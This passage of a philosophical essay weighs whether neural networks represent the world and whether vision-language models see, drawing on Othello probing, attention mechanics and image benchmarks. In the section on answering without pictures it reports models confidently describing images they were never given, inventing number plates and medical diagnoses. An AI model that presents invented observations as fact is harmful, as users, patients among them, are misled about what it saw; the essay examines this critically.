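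Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, bases her answer on theories of human vision. One of them describes a filter that takes the brightness at each point in the retinal image and calculates how sharply it changes. On her view, the filter's states have mathematical content because they stand for the calculation's numerical inputs and outputs. The filter could do the same calculation in an ear. When scientists add that one of its states represents an edge, they are explaining how the calculation helps an animal see what is where. Egan calls this addition an "intentional gloss" and says it isn't part of the theory proper.

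She imagines two identical visual mechanisms, one on Earth and one on another planet. A certain state of the mechanism correlates with the edges of objects on Earth, but with shadows on the other planet, where light behaves differently. An author who wanted to sell one textbook on both planets could say that the state represents "edgedows", a category covering edges and shadows. This description would be just as correct, though most readers would find it less helpful.

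Egan allows for misrepresentation, but only relative to a task. If a shadow in dim light produces the state that an edge usually produces, the filter has still done its calculation correctly. We call the result a mistake because the calculation hasn't helped the animal see what is there.

Realists think there is more to representation than this. According to the philosopher Shea, many successful explanations in cognitive science appeal to internal states that correlate with or correspond to things in the world and interact to carry out some task. He adds that natural selection and learning regularly produce such systems, so representation isn't only our way of describing them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses the Othello network as a case study and argues that if mental representation is a matter of carrying information, nothing in particular prevents language models from representing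 the world.

The interventions support the realist up to a point. Researchers altered the numbers that supposedly stood for one square and correctly predicted the effect on the network's moves, even for impossible boards. This would be hard to explain if the board were merely a convenient picture imposed by the researchers. But Egan can accept everything they found. The network calculates its predictions from 64 variables with three possible values each, and calling those values "discs" rather than "plants" adds nothing to the prediction.

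Egan's view seems right about this network, because its training data contained nothing of Othello except the pattern of moves. The taxi networks give the realist a better case. The directions they were trained on followed actual streets, so a street that runs the wrong way in the map reconstructed from a network conflicts with Manhattan itself. Someone who thinks training can give a state a function could argue that the networks' states are about those streets and wrong about some of them.

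Her view also does not count against machines in particular. She developed it for the mechanisms of human sight, so if the content of a network's states is a gloss, so is the content of the early states in human vision.

None of this evidence shows that a subject sees the board. Harding limits her conditions to representation by parts of a system, not by a person. If Searle ran the Othello network with pencil and paper, a probe could recover the board from his notes, though he might think he was only doing arithmetic. The probe would show that one stage of the calculation holds information that a later stage uses, but not whether the board appears to anyone.

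### What understanding adds

A model's internal state can represent a square on an Othello board without anything understanding how the squares affect one another. Someone who understands Othello knows which discs make a move legal, can use that knowledge in new situations, and can notice when they are wrong about the board.

The Othello network does well on the first of these. Li and colleagues altered one square at a time and measured how much each change affected the probability of the network's top predicted move. For the network trained on random games, the squares with the largest effect were almost always those that made the move legal. Its success with impossible boards also suggests that it had learned how moves depend on discs, since those boards couldn't have appeared in its training data.

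It does less well at transfer, judging by the tests with arbitrary labels. Vafa and colleagues also asked networks to learn new facts about the board, such as whether there were more black discs than white. The kinds of network whose answers followed the board more closely in the first test also learned these facts better. This is good evidence that the first test measures something useful, and that networks can build on the board to different degrees.

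When Li and colleagues changed a disc at one layer of the network, the next layer sometimes changed it back, and they had to repeat the intervention at each later layer to make it last. This looks like recognising an error, but the later layers also use information about the earlier moves, which the intervention hadn't touched. The network may have just worked out the square again, as a calculator gives the right answer when you repeat a sum. To recognise an error, it would also need some state that marked the earlier value as wrong.

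These mixed results fit an account in which intelligence comes in degrees. Choi places it on a continuous scale from logic gates to brains, and takes knowing multiplication to mean having a general method, not a table of answers. Choi also argues that the rulebook in Searle's room must contain methods as well as stored answers, because someone could ask about infinitely many sums in Chinese. The people who wrote the book needed to understand arithmetic, but the book works for questions they never considered.

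Choi leaves understanding to a separate paper, but the account helps explain the planetary network. The network has 109 million stored numbers and predicts orbits in solar systems that were not in its training data. This is the best evidence from 2025 that such a system has learned more than a list of cases. By Choi's standard, the network comes close to knowing how planets move without knowing anything about gravity. Vafa and colleagues compare this with Kepler, who described the planets' orbits very accurately before Newton explained them. Most people would say that Kepler understood something about planets, though less than Newton did.

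A weakness of Choi's account is that the verdict depends on how we choose the domain. The network succeeds if the domain is positions alone and fails if it also includes forces. The network seems to lack an understanding of how positions and forces are connected, and counting correct answers in each domain separately doesn't capture that.

Ruyant is more sceptical, arguing in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that language models don't directly represent the world. Instead, they represent a class of appropriate texts that their makers have constructed, and people mostly use them to generate fictitious members of that class. On this view, a model's paragraph about Paris is like an invented letter in a convincing style, which may contain true sentences but isn't a report from someone who knows the city.

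The best recent evidence for this view is that Vafa and colleagues' networks often kept only the information about the board needed to continue the game. We would expect this from something that represents acceptable sequences instead of the situations behind them. But Ruyant is asking what a whole model represents, in the way a scientist's model of the weather represents the weather. Even if a whole model represents a class of texts, one part of it might still track something else, as the Othello network's states track discs to produce acceptable moves.

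Later training might connect a model to the world more directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the stage at which people reward better answers. Schüle disagrees because he thinks this stage mainly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations largely unchanged. He points out that earlier GPT models had similar abilities with meaning before anyone trained them this way. That is some evidence for his view, but similar abilities can depend on different internal states. Probing a model before and after this training would be a better test.

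The networks in these experiments are also small, and most were trained on only one kind of sequence. A large language model's training data includes textbooks that state Newton's law, so the model could give the right formula for gravity without having derived it from orbits. To test its understanding, researchers could invent a law of force that no book describes, give the model a few examples, and then ask about cases where the two laws predict different results.

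## Whether vision models see what they describe

Unlike the networks that learned Othello moves and taxi routes, a vision-language model receives pictures. If you give it a photograph of a kitchen and ask what is on the table, it may answer "a white cup". A person who gave that answer would normally have seen the cup, but the model might have guessed, since cups are common on kitchen tables. A right answer therefore doesn't show that the model relied much on the photograph.

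### From a picture to a sentence

Designs vary, but most of these models work roughly as follows.

1. Software cuts the picture into small squares called patches. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, cut into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches.
2. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a patch is a list of 588 numbers. A network called the vision encoder converts each patch into a vector (another list of numbers) that also reflects the patch's position.
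3. The encoder revises these vectors layer by layer, mixing in information from other patches. A plain white patch might come from a cup or a wall, and its vector can come to reflect which.
4. A projection layer converts the vectors into the format that the language model uses for pieces of text.
5. The language model takes these vectors together with the user's question and predicts the next word, as it does with text alone.

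*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) points out that in many models the encoder processes the picture without using the question. It produces the same vectors whether the user asks about the cup or the curtains.

### Attention as a weighted average

The mixing in step 3 and much of the calculation in step 5 use an operation that engineers call attention. Suppose the model is about to produce a word and has only three patches to draw on, which show a cup, a table and a wall. It scores each patch by comparing a vector for the patch with a vector for its current place in the sentence, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

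weight = *e*^score / (sum of *e*^score over all the patches)

| Patch | Score | *e*^score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Table | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Wall | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Finally, the model averages the information from the patches using these weights. If one of the numbers it is averaging is 10 for the cup, 4 for the table and 0 for the wall, the result is about 7.6. The model's weights depend on what the patches contain, whereas the blur tool in a photo editor, which also takes weighted averages, uses the same weights on every picture.

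When someone looks for a cup, we say that the person selects it. In the network, the attention scores come from multiplying the input by numbers set during training, and nothing corresponds to the person unless we count the whole model.

The person also has a purpose, such as wanting a drink. The network's attention weights are the way they are because they improved its predictions in training. The user's question can influence these weights inside the language model, so asking about the table may increase the table's weight, which is at least something like looking for an answer. The question often has no influence on the weights in the encoder.

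People who concentrate on one thing miss others, as the gorilla experiment showed. The network gives every patch some weight, and even the wall contributes 9%. Some weights can be tiny, since a patch whose score is 10 points below another's gets less than a twenty-thousandth of its weight, but the network has to score every patch before it can ignore any of them. It also has no single focus. According to Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the models of that name, the language model in Qwen3.5-27B has 16 layers with this kind of attention and 24 "heads" in each. A head is a separate copy of the operation that calculates its own weights, so the model calculates 384 sets of weights for every piece of text or picture.

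One could call this attention in the philosophers' sense by appealing to Wu, for whom attention is selection that guides action, or to Watzl, for whom it gives the mind an order of priority. The weights do rank the patches, and the ranking affects what the model writes. *Survey on Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2023) compares the operation to selection and shifting in human attention. When a network processes "it" in a sentence about a tired animal, one head gives most weight to "the animal", which the survey likens to selection, and another gives most weight to "tired", which it likens to shifting. The second comparison is weak because the heads work at the same time, so nothing moves from one word to the other.

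The case against is stronger. Wu and Watzl both describe attention as something a subject does, and a head looks much more like the filter in the optic nerve that Wu's account excludes. *Exploring the role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture* (2023) adds that the heads in a layer work independently of one another, whereas human attention is integrated, and that attention in these networks doesn't drive active perception. A high attention weight doesn't move a camera the way attending to a noise can lead a person to turn and look. *From Cognition to Computation* (2024) also finds that human attention and attention in these networks differ in their capacity limits and in the role of intention.

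So this operation doesn't supply the act that Olivi required, though Lind might disagree, having expected the right selective processes to be enough. If Burge is right that human sight also comes from automatic processing, the lack of an act inside the network is no reason to call the model blind, and we have to look at what it does with pictures.

### Answering without the picture

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) used a simple test, asking models 200 questions about pictures they hadn't been given, such as what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind that testers often use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. They invented number plates and expiry dates. Gemini 3 Pro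 was also asked 200 times for a diagnosis from each of several kinds of missing medical image, and it reported diseases far more often than it said the patient was normal or gave no diagnosis.

GY denied seeing things that were in front of him and then judged them correctly, whereas these models describe things without being given a picture. A fluent description is therefore no evidence that a model has used a picture. Neither is an explanation that mentions visual details, because the invented explanations read just like the others.

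Right answers are also weaker evidence than they seem. When Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six standard tests of visual understanding without the pictures, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Luck accounts for part of this. One of the tests consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 80% with the pictures would keep more than 60% of its accuracy by tossing a coin. But the researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same collection. Luck doesn't explain that result, so the model must have learned patterns in how people write such questions.

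To find out what the pictures add, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without seeing the picture. On the remaining questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 81.0% to 72.8% on a test of academic subjects and from 68.8% to 23.2% on a test about microscope images. GPT-5.1's score on the microscope test fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

The filter is partly responsible for the second fall, so the fall doesn't prove that the models ignored the microscope images. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, and GPT-5.1 scored lower than that. Removing the questions that models got right without a picture leaves those whose wording leads models to the wrong answer. We can conclude only that the microscope images didn't help enough to overcome the misleading wording. The first result is good evidence that pictures make a difference, since the models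 had failed all of those questions without them.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests why models behave this way. If the question alone usually predicts the answer, a model that ignores the picture does almost as well in training as one that uses it. Training data also never includes questions with missing pictures, so models never learn to point out that a picture is missing and instead fill in a likely one. People tend to publish medical images because they show something wrong, which would explain the invented diseases. Across ten subject areas, having the picture improved accuracy by between about 1 and 77 percentage points, so even a single model's use of pictures varies by subject.

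### Circles, crossings and tangled lines

Another way to rule out guessing is to ask about simple shapes, where nobody could predict the answer from the question. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues gave four leading models of 2024 seven tasks, such as saying whether two circles overlap, how often two lines cross or which letter of a word has a ring around it. The models averaged 58%, where chance was 24% and the researchers expected people to get everything right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 78%. Scores were close to 100% when there was more space between the shapes.

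"Blind" isn't quite the right word for these failures, because the encoder's vectors contained the information needed to answer. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes on those vectors in two small models whose internals they could examine, and the probes answered the questions about circles and crossing lines with at least 99.47% accuracy. The language model failed to use that information. In Harding's terms, the encoder's states met the first condition for representation but, for this task, failed the second.

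Newer models do much better. Qwen reports 75.8% for GPT-5-mini on the same tasks, 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 97% for its own Qwen3.5 models. These are a developer's own figures, and the tasks have been public since 2024, so developers may have trained models on similar pictures. Still, the 2024 scores don't establish a limit on what such models can do.

Other simple tasks remained hard for longer. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 388 puzzles that depend as little as possible on language, such as finding the odd one out or following a line through a tangle. Adults scored 94.1%, and the best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. On the tangled-line puzzles it scored only 13.2%, while GPT-5.2, a weaker model overall, scored 31.6%. Qwen reports that Qwen3.5-27B scores 96.9% on the circles and crossings but 34.8% on *BabyVision* without tools, so success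 on one set of simple shapes doesn't carry over to another.

*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the first half of 2026. On questions with pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 67% and GPT-5.5 about 59%, and no model scored above 60% on counting objects in images. The scores are lower than they would be on ordinary questions, because students chose questions that chatbots of October 2025 had failed. Only about 43 questions have pictures, so the gap between the two leading models is three or four questions.

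These errors are evidence that models lack some abilities people have. They don't show that models see nothing, because someone with blurred vision also miscounts overlapping circles.

### Constancies and illusions

Researchers have also started to test models for constancy, Burge's criterion. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes tests of colour, size and shape. One aim is to find out whether a model can tell a wall's own colour from the effect of the lighting, or only repeats colour patterns from its training data. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), which covers charts and diagrams from scientific papers, gives a hint about shape. GPT-5.2's score fell from 91.6 to 70.2 when the researchers rotated the figures, while visual noise barely changed it. People also find a sideways chart harder to read, so the fall suggests that the model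 handles rotation imperfectly rather than not at all.

Visual illusions caused by constancies provide a less direct test. In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares of a chessboard are printed in the same grey, but one lies in a painted shadow and looks lighter. The visual system allows for the shadow, as it should with a real chessboard. A model that made the same mistake might be allowing for the shadow too, or it might be repeating reports in its training data that people find the shaded square lighter.

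In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by altering famous illusions in which two identical lines or circles look different, so that the two actually differed by varying amounts. Plain versions left out the surrounding elements that cause the illusion. A model was marked correct only if it answered correctly both when asked whether the two were the same and when asked whether they were different.

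| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, changed | Plain, original | Plain, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

GPT-5 seems unaffected by the original illusions, but when the figures were changed, its score stayed between 0% and 5%, even for differences that about 95% of people detected. It apparently recognised a famous figure and gave the textbook answer.

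The table doesn't support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that Claude Haiku 4.5 relies more on the picture itself. A model that always answered "same" would score 100% on the original illusions and 0% on the changed ones, and a model that guessed at random would score about 50% on both. Both would average about 50%, and all three models average about 48%. They differ in which answer they favour, but none shows much ability to tell the original illusions from the changed ones. On the plain pictures they average between 69% and 74%, so they can detect many of the differences when they don't recognise the figure.

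Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its score on altered versions of size illusions by 64 points but lowered its score on the originals by 84. Sun and colleagues take the rise as a sign of visual ability that the model's reliance on memory had obscured. A model that had switched from answering "same" to answering "different" would show the same pattern.

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. He drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions, including versions that push people towards the opposite mistake and controls without the elements that cause the illusion. Some versions of the question asked how things looked, one asked how they really were, and others named the illusion or gave away the true answer.

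When he asked for the physical truth, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. When he asked how things looked, Sonnet gave illusory answers again, even after he had told it that the two things were the same. When Sonnet could reason before answering and picked a side, it chose the one that looks longer, larger or lighter to people 85% of the time. That figure combines the original and reversed pictures, so always saying "top" would have given only 50%. For the checker shadow, the figure was 100%. Haiku, when it couldn't reason first, was close to chance at 55%.

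Five of the illusions gave a very different result. Watanabe turned the discs in the Kanizsa figure so that their cut-out wedges faced outward, which stops people from seeing the undrawn triangle. The models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time, and Sonnet reported it more often in these controls than in the real illusion. In a trial run, the illusion's name and typical answer had appeared in summaries of the models' reasoning before the models answered.

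Human-like errors are therefore not enough to show perception. The models' reports of the Kanizsa triangle came from recognising the figure. The checker-shadow answers are better evidence, because they changed when the shadow did. But a model could have learned that people call the shaded square lighter, found the shaded square, and applied the rule. It would then have detected the shadow without misjudging the grey the way we do. Watanabe accepts that his data can't separate the two explanations.

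The correct answers to the physical question are ambiguous too. Watanabe included pictures with a real difference of 10% only among the controls, and Sonnet got almost all of those right. A model that recognised the illusions could have answered "the same" because that is the usual solution, as GPT-5 seems to have done. A better test would train a probe to read line lengths or shades of grey from the encoder's vectors for plain pictures, then apply it to the illusions. If the estimates were already wrong in the encoder, the error would have arisen before the model could repeat any words.

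### Choosing where to look

All these models received a picture somebody else had framed. Some systems can also choose what to look at. Suppose a user sends a large photograph of a harbour and asks for the number on a boat's hull. The model finds the boat but can't read the number, so it picks a rectangle around the hull and runs a program that crops and enlarges it. The enlarged piece goes through the encoder as a new picture, and if the number is still too small, the model can crop again.

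Qwen reports that giving Qwen3.5-27B a tool raises its score from 89.0% to 93.7% on V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, and from 34.8% to 44.6% on *BabyVision*. The tool is apparently a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes. The gains may not all come from looking more closely, since a program can also measure a line or count pixels. Santelmo and colleagues found that tools sometimes made models less accurate.

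Cropping is much closer to an act of attention than the weighted averages are. The model selects the boat to answer a question, leaves out the rest of the harbour, and can stay with the boat over several steps. This meets most of Kopp and Gärdenfors's requirements for a robot that attends. The remaining requirement is directing its sensors, which a robot would meet by turning its camera towards the boat. A moving camera also gathers information that wasn't in the first picture, such as the name painted on the boat's far side. A passive classifier, which puts one label on whatever picture it gets, does none of this.

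A critic could still ask whether the model uses the crop, or enlarges the hull and then prints a number it would have guessed anyway. We could test this by secretly replacing the crop with one that shows a different number. If the answer changes to match, the model is reading the crop.

If the model passes, Olivi's follower can point to the act of attention that was missing, but faces the same difficulty as with the robot that selects bricks. To place the rectangle correctly, the model must already have found the boat in the whole photograph, so cropping can't be what makes its states about the boat.

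Another objection is that only the user wanted the number, because the model wants nothing. This is less convincing when a system has its own task to finish, as when a delivery robot looks behind a pillar because a parcel has rolled there, though the robot's makers gave it that task. Neither cropping an image nor turning a camera shows whether the system has subjective experience, since the blindsight patient GY attended to places where he said he saw nothing.
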